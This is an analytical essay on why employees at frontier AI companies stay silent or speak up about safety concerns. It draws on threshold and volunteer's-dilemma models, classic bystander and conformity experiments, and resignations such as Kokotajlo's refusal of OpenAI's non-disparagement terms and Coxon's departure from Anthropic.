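A workforce can be very worried and still completely silent. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which every member has a threshold of 1. They are all eager to act and need only one person to go first, but nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody ever acts. Granovetter's first crowd is much more reluctant, with an average threshold of 49.5, yet all of its members act.

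Chains also break when people can't see who has acted. Granovetter simulated crowds in which friends influenced people more than strangers did. Even with thresholds running from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter. Secrecy between projects at a frontier company could have the same effect, because the engineer who would have spoken second may never learn that someone on another team spoke first.

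But chance can restart a stalled chain. Macy and Evtushenko let people in their simulations sometimes act before their threshold was met or hold back after it was. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation. With an average error rate of about 3%, all of them did within about 25 rounds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable, so a small safety team may stay stuck where a large workforce would not. But people in the simulations could withdraw without penalty, whereas an engineer who speaks on impulse can't take it back. Neither paper tested its model on real people.

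Silence can still be evidence that people aren't worried, but its strength depends on how likely worried people are to speak. Suppose nobody on a team of ten speaks, and an outsider had thought it equally likely that all of them were worried or that none were. By Diekmann's formula, with a cost of half the benefit, ten worried people would all stay silent 46% of the time, so the outsider should lower the chance that they are worried from 50% to about 32%. If each worried person spoke 20% of the time, as in Kopányi-Peuker's groups of 15 at the same cost, the chance should fall to about 10%. But if all ten had a threshold of 1, they would stay silent even if they were worried, and the outsider would learn nothing. A manager who takes a lack of complaints as a sign of confidence is assuming that employees have little to lose by complaining.

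### Why some employees speak anyway

All these games assume that an employee gains enough from a successful warning to make speaking worthwhile. If she counts only her own interests, she almost never does. The engineer who faces a 30% risk of losing $1.2 million in shares has an expected loss of $360,000. If her warning reduced everyone's risk of dying in an AI-assisted attack by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 lives on average among eight billion people. But to accept the loss for the reduction in her own risk alone, she would have to value her life at $360 billion.

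A purely selfish engineer would keep quiet even if she were the only witness. She isn't in a volunteer's dilemma, because the cost of speaking up, K, is far larger than her own benefit, U. But if she cares about other people and values each of the 8,000 lives at more than $45, the warning is worth more than $360,000 to her.

She may care about the outcome and still wait, because if a colleague gives the warning, the same 8,000 people survive and she keeps her shares. Ten conscientious engineers can therefore face the same volunteer's dilemma as ten tenants with a broken boiler.

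A different kind of conscience does stop her from waiting. Some people want to do the right thing themselves and would not be satisfied if someone else did it. Goeree and colleagues added this motive to their model as a "warm glow", a benefit that only volunteers receive. In Diekmann's formula, it reduces K. If the glow is worth more than the cost, the person speaks whatever anyone else does, so her threshold is 0. Goeree and colleagues found that how often individuals volunteered varied more than random error could explain, so some people probably feel this motive much more strongly than others.

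They also tried a model in which people dislike volunteering when somebody else already has. That dislike would discourage a second person from repeating a report, but it probably matters less for safety concerns at AI companies, where a second report adds credibility to the first.

Concern for their reputation can lead employees to speak up or to stay quiet. In a team whose members regularly raise problems, someone who hides one may look negligent, but in a team where nobody raises them, the first to speak may look disloyal. Someone who wants the public attention that the first named critic gets has a reason to hurry, and may speak before the evidence is good enough.

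Employees also differ in how much they would lose by speaking. When everyone knows these differences, Diekmann's equilibrium has a strange implication: the person with more to lose speaks more often. Suppose two engineers have seen a result, and stopping the release is worth 10 to each. One would lose 2 by speaking, because she is a citizen with savings, and the other would lose 8, because he is on a visa. In equilibrium, each speaks just often enough to keep the other indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so the visa holder speaks 80% of the time and the citizen only 20%.

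Weesie's (1994) model, which Hillenbrand and colleagues use, is more believable. In it, people know how much of a burden volunteering would be for them but have only a general idea of the burden on everyone else, and those with the lowest burden relative to their benefit volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues' results partly support this. Workers who found the rating task tiring, dull or upsetting volunteered less, but those who had taken longer over it did not volunteer less.

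On this model, the person most likely to speak first at an AI company is someone with vested shares, a secure right to stay in the country and another job to go to. Colleagues can often guess who that is and may wait for that person. But a wealthy senior researcher may have reasons to keep quiet that colleagues don't know about, such as a sick relative on the company's health insurance.

Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about large groups. If people dislike gambling on unknown odds, a large enough group will include some members who always volunteer and others who never do, so somebody is certain to act. But those who always volunteer must first know there is something to report, and at a company that limits test results to a few staff, they may never see the result that matters.

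## How colleagues' silence and support change what people do

An engineer who sees an odd test result has to decide what it means before deciding whether to report it, and one of the easiest ways to judge it is to see how her colleagues react. If they carry on working, she may conclude that the result is harmless, but if one of them says it looks bad, she may find it much easier to agree. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1950s, mostly with students and strangers.

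### When nobody else reacts

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Most students who sat alone reported it. Someone reported it in only three of the eight three-person groups, even after smoke had filled the room, according to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. If the people in each group decided independently, that rate would mean each had only about a 15% chance of reporting. When two of the three were actors told to ignore the smoke, hardly any of the real participants reported it.

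The students in these groups could see one another. Each probably tried to look calm while deciding whether the smoke was dangerous, which gave the others a reason to think it wasn't.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes another experiment, in which 72 New York University students each sat in a separate room for a discussion over an intercom, so that nobody could see anyone else. One of the other speakers, who was a recording, mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he seemed to have one, choked, said he was going to die and went quiet. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so a student who believed that others were listening couldn't find out what they were doing.

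The table gives the results for the female students. The last column is calculated from the individual rates with the formula Darley and Latané used for imaginary groups.

| Other listeners she believed in | Students | Reported before the victim went quiet | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 85% |
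| 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each student was much less likely to act if she thought four others had heard. But a victim with five listeners has five chances of help, and by the time he went quiet, these almost exactly made up for each listener's reluctance. Help came more slowly, however. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds he had about a 50% chance of help from a single listener and none from five. Delay can matter at an AI company too. At OpenAI, only days separated the security incident of July 5 from the break-in at Hugging Face, so a warning a week late would have been useless.

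Many of the students who failed to report the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that most of those who failed to report were still undecided, torn between guilt about doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves. But no one who had been silent for three minutes reported the seizure afterwards. An employee who takes the weekend to think about a worrying log may still be undecided on Monday, and by then she also has to explain why she waited.

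Personality measures barely predicted who would report the seizure. All five students who believed the other listener was a premedical student with hospital experience reported it in time, rather than leaving it to someone better qualified. Five people are too few to establish much, but the result doesn't support the idea that junior staff automatically leave a problem to a senior researcher.

When Darley and Latané asked them afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had known others were listening but that this had not changed what they did. The table shows that it made a large difference. A survey asking AI employees whether their colleagues' silence affects them would therefore probably underestimate the effect.

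### When the bystander effect weakens

The bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present. Darley and Latané began studying it after a newspaper reported that 38 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and done nothing. Historians and psychologists have since questioned that report, and later research has narrowed the conditions under which the effect is known to hold.

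*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations. Roughly, if half of people would help when alone, about 35% would help with others present. This drop is much smaller than the one in the seizure experiment.

The effect was weaker than average when the emergency was dangerous, when the attacker was present and when helpers risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and are less likely to doubt that it is real. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, against 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the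 figures were 44% and 40%.

By this standard, a safety concern at an AI company looks more like the case of the small man. An odd log entry isn't obviously an emergency, and the person who reports it risks her career rather than physical harm. But Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker bystander effect when the bystanders were not strangers, as is the case among longtime coworkers. The lack of obvious danger would strengthen the effect and familiarity would weaken it, and the meta-analysis doesn't show which would matter more in an office.

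In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander did something to calm the conflict or help the victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened, so roughly three in four did nothing. Each extra bystander raised the odds of someone intervening by about 10%.

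Philpot and colleagues used camera footage to study what crowds do. They didn't test whether each bystander would have been more likely to act if alone, so their results are compatible with Darley and Latané's experiments, which tested what one person will do. Philpot and colleagues cite a 2008 re-analysis of older experiments that likewise found help more likely in larger groups when bystanders were apart but knew about one another. In the volunteering games played for money, larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer.

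The 90.9% figure is probably somewhat high for a comparison with whistleblowing, because it includes bystanders who only made a calming gesture. But the silent recordings also missed anyone who shouted for the fight to stop. Earlier researchers who used other methods got very different numbers. One study of police files found that bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8% of incidents, while another found that somebody intervened in 73.8%. Because Philpot and colleagues only observed crowds, they can't be sure that the extra people caused the extra help.

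*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review that covers this research, concludes that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies. That may well be true of street violence, where everyone can see the fight and when the first person steps in, but an engineer at a secretive AI company often cannot see the safety problem or whether a colleague has already spoken up.

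### When people misjudge what their colleagues think

A student at the intercom could assume that somebody else was already getting help, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A student in the smoky room was more likely to assume that nobody else was worried and that there was nothing to report. That belief can grow into pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. According to *Defending Others Online*, a study of how people respond to hate speech, this starts when bystanders take one another's inaction as a sign that nobody needs help.

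Suppose eight people on a team of ten are worried about a release, and each would say so if she thought at least four others were worried too. Each of the eight believes that only two others are. All eight keep quiet in the meeting, which makes each more certain that few of her colleagues share her worry. An anonymous poll could lead them to speak up by showing how many are worried, without changing anyone's opinion of the release.

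The same poll could do harm if the real obstacle were diffusion of responsibility. Once an engineer knows that seven colleagues share her worry, she may expect one of them to report it. The online workers who rated hate speech instead volunteered more when they expected a teammate to volunteer, though they had little to lose.

The best evidence that correcting such beliefs changes behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands the final say on whether their wives worked. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found in *Misperceived Social Norms* that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many others agreed. According to an earlier manuscript by Bursztyn and colleagues, the men misjudged even their own neighbours.

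The researchers then told a random group of the men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though they had to give something up to do so. Bursztyn and colleagues reported in a 2018 version of the paper that, four months later, these men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, women who learned the true level of support were more likely to switch from a home-based job collecting survey data to a better-paid version outside the home.

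This is strong evidence because the information was given to people at random and the researchers measured what people did, not what they said they would do. But an anonymous poll may not have as large an effect at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because a husband who fears other men's disapproval has little left to fear once he knows they agree with him. An engineer who learns that her colleagues agree with her can stop worrying about looking foolish, but she can still be fired and lose her shares and her visa.

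It is also unclear how common pluralistic ignorance is at these companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people there voiced their fears only in private, and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. The organisers of one joint letter meant it to show employees where others stood. This suggests that some people hide their worries. To show that most employees are worried and believe that most others aren't, a researcher would have to ask a representative sample of staff what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey can't show this because its respondents chose to take part.

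A proper survey might also show that few people are worried. An engineer who learned that she was in a small minority would know more accurately what her colleagues think, but she would probably be less willing to speak up, even if she was right about the model.

### Why employees say they keep quiet

Embarrassment is a common reason for silence in ordinary offices. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about problems they had not raised with their bosses. Psych Safety's summary of the study reports that 34 of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor.

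Milliken and colleagues found that the reason employees gave most often for staying silent was fear that others would see them in a bad light, which would damage relationships they valued. This fear concerns colleagues as much as managers, which helps explain why an employee with a secure job may stay silent. It also helps explain why friendship within a team can discourage candour, since saying that a release is unsafe often means saying that the friend who tested it did a poor job.

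Many also doubted that speaking up would achieve anything, which was the third most common reason for staying silent, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes later research by Morrison, See and Pan, who found that a sense of powerlessness played a key part. They used a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries.

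The 85% figure is less striking than it looks, because almost anyone with a few years' experience can remember keeping quiet once, and the interviewees, who came from part-time MBA classes, were not typical workers. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. These included fear of damaging a relationship and doubt that anything would change, which need different responses. A colleague who says "I'm worried too" can relieve the fear. But if the board has ignored five previous warnings, the doubt is reasonable, and another sympathetic colleague does little to remove it.

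People may talk more freely if somebody asks them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. It argues that employees may tell these reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management, but warns that staff may also censor themselves. If a reviewer interviews a whole team, nobody has to come forward alone. Managers would also find it harder to work out who said what, though they could probably guess in a team of three.

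### One ally against a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of students a line and asked which of three other lines matched it in length. People who did the task alone almost never got it wrong. In each group, only one student was a real participant. The rest were actors, who on certain rounds all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. Most participants went along with the actors at least once, although they still gave the right answer more often than not.

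Asch then added one ally, another actor who answered correctly, and participants agreed with the wrong majority far less often. Participants also found it easier to report what they saw when the ally gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's, which suggests that much of the pressure came from the group's unanimity. Similarly, an engineer who thinks a release is unsafe because of its hacking ability might gain courage from a colleague who objects to it for a different reason, such as privacy.

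Participants made more mistakes after losing their ally, but how many more depended on how they lost him. In one version, the ally began agreeing with the majority halfway through, and participants then gave way almost as often as if they had never had an ally. In another, he left the room with an innocent excuse, and mistakes rose less, perhaps because participants still drew some confidence from knowing that another person had seen what they saw.

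This distinction may matter when an AI researcher stops raising a concern inside the company. A researcher who resigns but keeps his view is more like the ally who left the room, because the colleagues who remain can still remember that a competent person agreed with them. A researcher who withdraws the concern after talking with management is more like the ally who switched sides, and colleagues can't tell whether new evidence or pressure changed his mind.

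Unlike an AI employee, Asch's participants could check the answer with their own eyes, and nobody could punish them for giving it. An ally reassured them that they were seeing correctly and wouldn't be alone in dissenting. A colleague who agrees that a model is dangerous can offer the same reassurance, but both of them may still be wrong. If a majority of competent engineers disagrees with them, that is evidence against their view, whereas the majority in Asch's experiments was made up of actors.

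### Peers who refuse an order

Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, begun in 1961, come closer to a conflict with an employer because the pressure came from someone in charge. An experimenter told each participant to give another person, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to increase the voltage each time. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he protested, cried out and demanded to leave. In the best-known versions, most participants continued to the highest voltage.

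In one variant of Milgram's obedience experiment, the participant worked alongside two other teachers, both actors. One refused to go on when the learner demanded to leave, and the other refused a little later. The experimenter then told the participant to continue alone. Very few participants went to the end, so this was among the most effective ways Milgram found to reduce obedience.

Milgram thought the two refusals worked partly by making the participant realise that he could refuse. They also showed him that very little happened to people who did, since the experimenter objected but the two men just stopped taking part. At an AI company, colleagues can likewise judge the risk of objecting by what happens to the first person who speaks. If the company thanks her and investigates, they learn that objecting is fairly safe, but if it dismisses her, they may become more cautious than if she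 had said nothing.

Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication of Milgram's experiment was less encouraging. To protect his participants, he ended each session shortly after the learner first demanded to be let out, because most of Milgram's participants who continued past that point had gone on to give the highest shock. In one condition, an actor began as the teacher, hesitated when the learner first cried out, and soon refused to continue. The experimenter then asked the real participant to take over. Burger expected the refusal to make a considerable difference, but participants who had watched it were only slightly less likely to continue than those who hadn't, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

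Two refusals may be more persuasive than one because a single person who stops can look unusually squeamish, and it is harder to think that of two people in a row.

Timing could explain the conflict as well. Burger's actor stopped after a groan or two, before the learner had asked to leave, so his refusal may have looked premature. Milgram's actors stopped once the learner was demanding his release, when the participant could hear why they objected. An OpenAI employee who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in was in the same position as Burger's actor.

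Burger also gave his participants less time to change their minds. Milgram's participants had to keep giving stronger shocks while two people who had refused sat nearby, and a refusal that has no effect at first may still trouble someone's conscience ten minutes later. Burger's groups were also small, so he could have missed a moderate effect. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing one refusal with two at the same point in the procedure and under the same conditions, which neither man did.

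A single ally helped a great deal in Asch's experiment but hardly at all in Burger's. This may be because Asch's ally opposed a group of equals, while Burger's opposed the person running the session, who remained in charge and repeated the order. If so, a single sympathetic colleague will help an engineer more in an argument with her team than in one with her chief executive.

### What people do at work

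In an experiment published in 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange let participants report the person in charge, whereas Milgram's participants could only obey or refuse. A researcher at a Dutch university told students about a planned study of sensory deprivation. He admitted that earlier participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message to persuade others to take part, without mentioning those effects, and left the room. The student could use forms in the room to report the study anonymously to a research ethics committee.

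Most students wrote the message. A small minority refused, and even fewer reported the study. When the researchers described the situation to a separate group of students and asked what they would do, most said they would report it, and hardly anyone expected to obey.

The students who obeyed had no shares to lose, could report in secret and would probably never see the researcher again. They also had no colleague to consult, so the experiment suggests how people behave without any support. It is some evidence that reporting can be rare even when it carries little risk. But most of these students had only minutes to decide, and some might have reported the study after talking to a friend that evening. An employee at an AI company can usually talk to a friend before deciding, unless her project's confidentiality rules forbid it.

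Much of the research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do in an imagined situation, which weakens it because people don't always act as they predict. In 2005 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined earlier studies and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to people's intention to report than to whether they had actually reported. So if a survey finds that engineers with supportive colleagues are much more willing to speak up, we should expect a smaller difference in how many actually speak up.

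Part of that gap may come from how researchers measure intentions and actions. People who read an invented story have all the facts in front of them and can state an intention in a few seconds, while people who have seen real misconduct must recognise it, remember it and admit to the researcher that they did nothing. Even so, intentions are easy to state, so a manager learns very little from a staff survey in which people say that "everybody here would speak up".

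In research published in 2013, David Mayer and colleagues found that employees were more inclined to report misconduct inside the organisation when their supervisor set an ethical example, especially if their co-workers did too. Fear of retaliation seemed to explain part of this. An engineer may trust her manager completely and still dread the reaction of a team whose release she is about to delay. Sometimes a team agrees that something is wrong, but nobody trusts the manager enough to tell him.

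Surveys of this kind can't fully separate cause from effect. An ethical workplace may encourage reporting, but frequent reporting may also make a workplace seem more ethical to respondents. Internal reporting is also the mildest route open to an employee of an AI company, so Mayer and colleagues' results are weak evidence about whether the same co-workers would support someone who took a document to a journalist, which many of them might see as a betrayal.

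### Why long acquaintance cuts both ways

Nearly all the experiments used strangers who would soon part. The tasks lasted minutes, and the worst likely outcome was an awkward conversation. Some of the findings should still apply at an AI company. People take the calm of others as evidence, find it hard to be the only dissenter, and are bad at predicting their own behaviour. These tendencies appeared even though the participants had little reason to care about one another's opinion, so they are unlikely to disappear among colleagues whose opinion matters for years.

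These effects may be larger or smaller among colleagues than in the experiments. Colleagues who know one another well can see when someone is worried and can talk over lunch, while the participants in Darley and Latané's intercom experiment could do neither. An engineer also knows which of her colleagues tends to panic and which never complains without cause, so a brief comment from someone whose judgment she trusts may influence her more than an unknown ally influenced the participants in Asch's experiments. But she has more to lose than they did if she misjudges a colleague, because a friend she confides in might tell their manager, and she may then lose both the friend and her job.

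People who work together for a long time also have time to get used to problems. In Milgram's experiment, the learner's cries grew worse within half an hour, whereas a safety team may see small irregularities for a year, none of them much worse than the last. Colleagues who once found them alarming may have stopped mentioning them. A newcomer is more likely to notice them but has the fewest friends at the company and usually no vested shares.

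### Sympathy, agreement and shared risk

"Support" can mean anything from a kind word in the corridor to a second signature on the complaint. Take our engineer again, with $1.2 million in shares still to vest and a 30% risk of dismissal if she speaks alone, and suppose that a colleague in the same position agrees with her. With invented figures for the other risks, the expected losses might look like this:

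| What the colleague does | Engineer's risk of dismissal | Her expected loss | Colleague's risk of dismissal | Colleague's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises in private | 30% | $360,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Agrees with her in a meeting | 25% | $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 |
| Signs the complaint with her | 20% | $240,000 | 20% | $240,000 |

A colleague who sympathises in private can reassure the engineer that she isn't imagining the danger. This matters if she doubts her own judgement, and it may also help her sleep. But her manager never hears of this support, so she is no harder to dismiss, and the rest of the team still thinks she is the only one who objects. If Asch's ally had waited until after the session to give the right answer, the participant would have faced a unanimous group throughout.

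A colleague who agrees aloud breaks that unanimity. The manager must now explain why two people are wrong, and a third who kept quiet out of embarrassment may join in. Agreeing in front of the boss is also better evidence of sincerity than a private message of support, because it carries some risk. But a colleague can agree with a person's concern and still leave her to deal with the consequences. If the company later dismisses her for mishandling a document, he can say that he only shared her view of the test.

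Signing the complaint removes that way out. In this example, it lowers the engineer's expected loss by $120,000 and raises her colleague's by $240,000, so their combined expected loss rises from $360,000 to $480,000. Whether the extra loss is worth it depends on how much more likely two signatures are to stop the release than one.

A colleague's promise to sign is less reliable than a signature, because the colleague can still back out. Two engineers may agree to raise a concern together at a meeting, but one of them still has to speak first. If the other then stays silent, the first has already voiced the concern and has lost her ally. Asch's participants were also harmed most when an ally deserted them.

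## Employees who resigned in order to speak

Colleagues can withdraw support they promised, and managers can break a promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up. Some employees avoid relying on either promise by resigning first. Once an employee has left, the company can't dismiss her, deny her a promotion or take her off a project. She can use her own name, answer journalists' questions and criticise her former managers, as long as she reveals nothing confidential.

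Employees usually lose more in shares by resigning to speak than by speaking and staying. If our engineer speaks in month 24, her expected loss is $360,000 if she stays, compared with a certain loss of all $1.2 million of her unvested shares if she resigns. She may still prefer to resign because she no longer wants to help build the models, or because she expects the company to dismiss her the day she talks to a newspaper, in which case staying would save her nothing.

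An employee who resigns in order to speak also loses access to test results, so she can't check a later claim by the company that it has fixed everything she criticised. Her colleagues have one fewer ally in the next argument about a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune in August that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025). Their departures may have alerted the public, but they also left fewer people inside to object.

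### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit contracts

Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. He told The New York Times that in 2023 he had urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to put more effort into safety, and that Altman agreed but little changed. In his parting message he warned that "the world isn't ready, and we aren't ready", according to the Times report, which NZ Herald syndicated. He announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, without mentioning the contract that OpenAI had asked him to sign as he left.

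That contract made departing employees choose between their money and their freedom to criticise. A letter, which Hasnain quotes from documents obtained by the news site Vox, told them that anyone with vested units, OpenAI's version of shares, had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. It also prohibited signers from admitting that the agreement existed, according to a passage from Vox's first report that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces.

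Employees who resign expect to lose unvested shares, but OpenAI was threatening to take vested ones. Business Insider reports that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy clause made the arrangement hard to discover, because the people who knew the terms best had mostly promised not to mention them. An outsider couldn't tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who wasn't allowed to voice any. Only people who were free of the agreement could say whether it bound them, so *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post co-written by Adam Scholl, recorded the seven people who had publicly reported being free. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* relays an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

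Three of the seven besides Kokotajlo either refused to sign the agreement or never received it, so the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz overstated slightly when he wrote that everybody before Kokotajlo had signed. But Kokotajlo was the one who made public what refusing could cost. On May 11, 2024, he confirmed in a forum comment that he had given up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Press estimates of the shares' value ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million. On the lower figure, the family would have had about $300,000 left.

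He didn't yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and he admitted that media attention scared him a little. He gave up the shares so that he would be free to criticise the company later.

On May 17, Vox's Kelsey Piper published the terms. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and said he hadn't known about it.

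Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the threat. In April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that manages OpenAI's shares, which gave it broad powers over them. His signature means that he approved the power he said he was unaware of, but it doesn't prove that he knew about it, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. According to Gizmodo, the leaked files also showed that OpenAI repeatedly pressured departing employees to sign. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

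On May 23, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said, according to NBC Los Angeles. The company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them, Quartz reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees.

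Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares, though he had expected to lose them when he refused to sign. Some of his admirers say that OpenAI gave them back, while the company says it never took them. According to Goldman (2024), OpenAI let about 400 current and former employees sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each in December 2024. A promise not to cancel shares would be worth less if their owners could never sell them.

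The timing makes it hard to fully accept Kwon's implication that OpenAI would have fixed the contracts anyway. The company had apparently known of the problem for weeks, yet it called Kokotajlo within hours of Piper's article. His forum comment had been public for six days by then, so his refusal probably wasn't enough by itself. Piper's reporting, backed by documents, turned his example into a scandal. AIWI notes that Piper has never confirmed how much of her reporting began with him.

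The benefit extended beyond Kokotajlo to former employees who had signed, who regained their freedom to speak without risking anything. The following month, Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it would not enforce the old ones. But Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise left every AI company legally free to propose such contracts again.

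Kokotajlo was still limited in what he could say, because he had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when he joined. He helped to organise the Right to Warn letter that June, and reporters hoped for revelations. His one specific complaint in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin and suggested that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. Kokotajlo had kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI by refusing to sign when he left, but he still wasn't free to publish most of the evidence for it. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI.

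### Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma

Jan Leike resigned during the same scandal, in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the company's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The claim about computing power was more specific than most public warnings, because a company can confirm or deny what share a team received.

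Sutskever left the same week, but as of January 2025 he had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar work, so he lost much less by resigning than an engineer with no other job prospects would.

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team. In his resignation letter of February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes both remarks. He also wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

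In the quoted passages, Sharma doesn't say which values Anthropic had set aside, or when. He planned to study poetry, and Landymore, who writes for the technology site Futurism, thought Sharma's reasons for leaving had little to do with the AI industry. That may be unfair to Sharma, who was still bound by confidentiality. But readers of the letter learn almost nothing about what Anthropic had done, only that a senior safety researcher was unhappy.

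### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and he wasn't known for speaking out about safety. He noticed when safety staff left OpenAI, Kokotajlo among them, but assumed that governments would slow AI development if necessary. A friend warned him that pretraining work might be dangerous but couldn't talk him out of it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

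In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could develop such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to an interview with The Wall Street Journal retold in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. On September 8, after four months at Anthropic, he resigned in a series of posts on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

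He gave up all his Anthropic shares. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that employees there must stay six months before any shares vest, and that he left two months short of that. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His objection in his posts was to the race itself. He expected that companies under pressure would eventually cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports Coxon's further argument that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't make that decision alone.

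An internal complaint can lead a manager to repeat a botched test, but it would have been of little use to Coxon because no manager at Anthropic could have ended the competition with OpenAI. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. His public warning repeated what, by his account, AI researchers already say to one another.

Coxon described executives and senior researchers who choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, outsiders know less about these fears than colleagues do. This differs from pluralistic ignorance, in which colleagues misjudge one another's views. It suggests that at least some insiders already know they aren't alone. But people confide in those they expect to sympathise, so he may have heard more fear than a typical colleague would.

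In his last post, he asked researchers at other AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because it was "happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions, according to the translation in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

### Who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any person) and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

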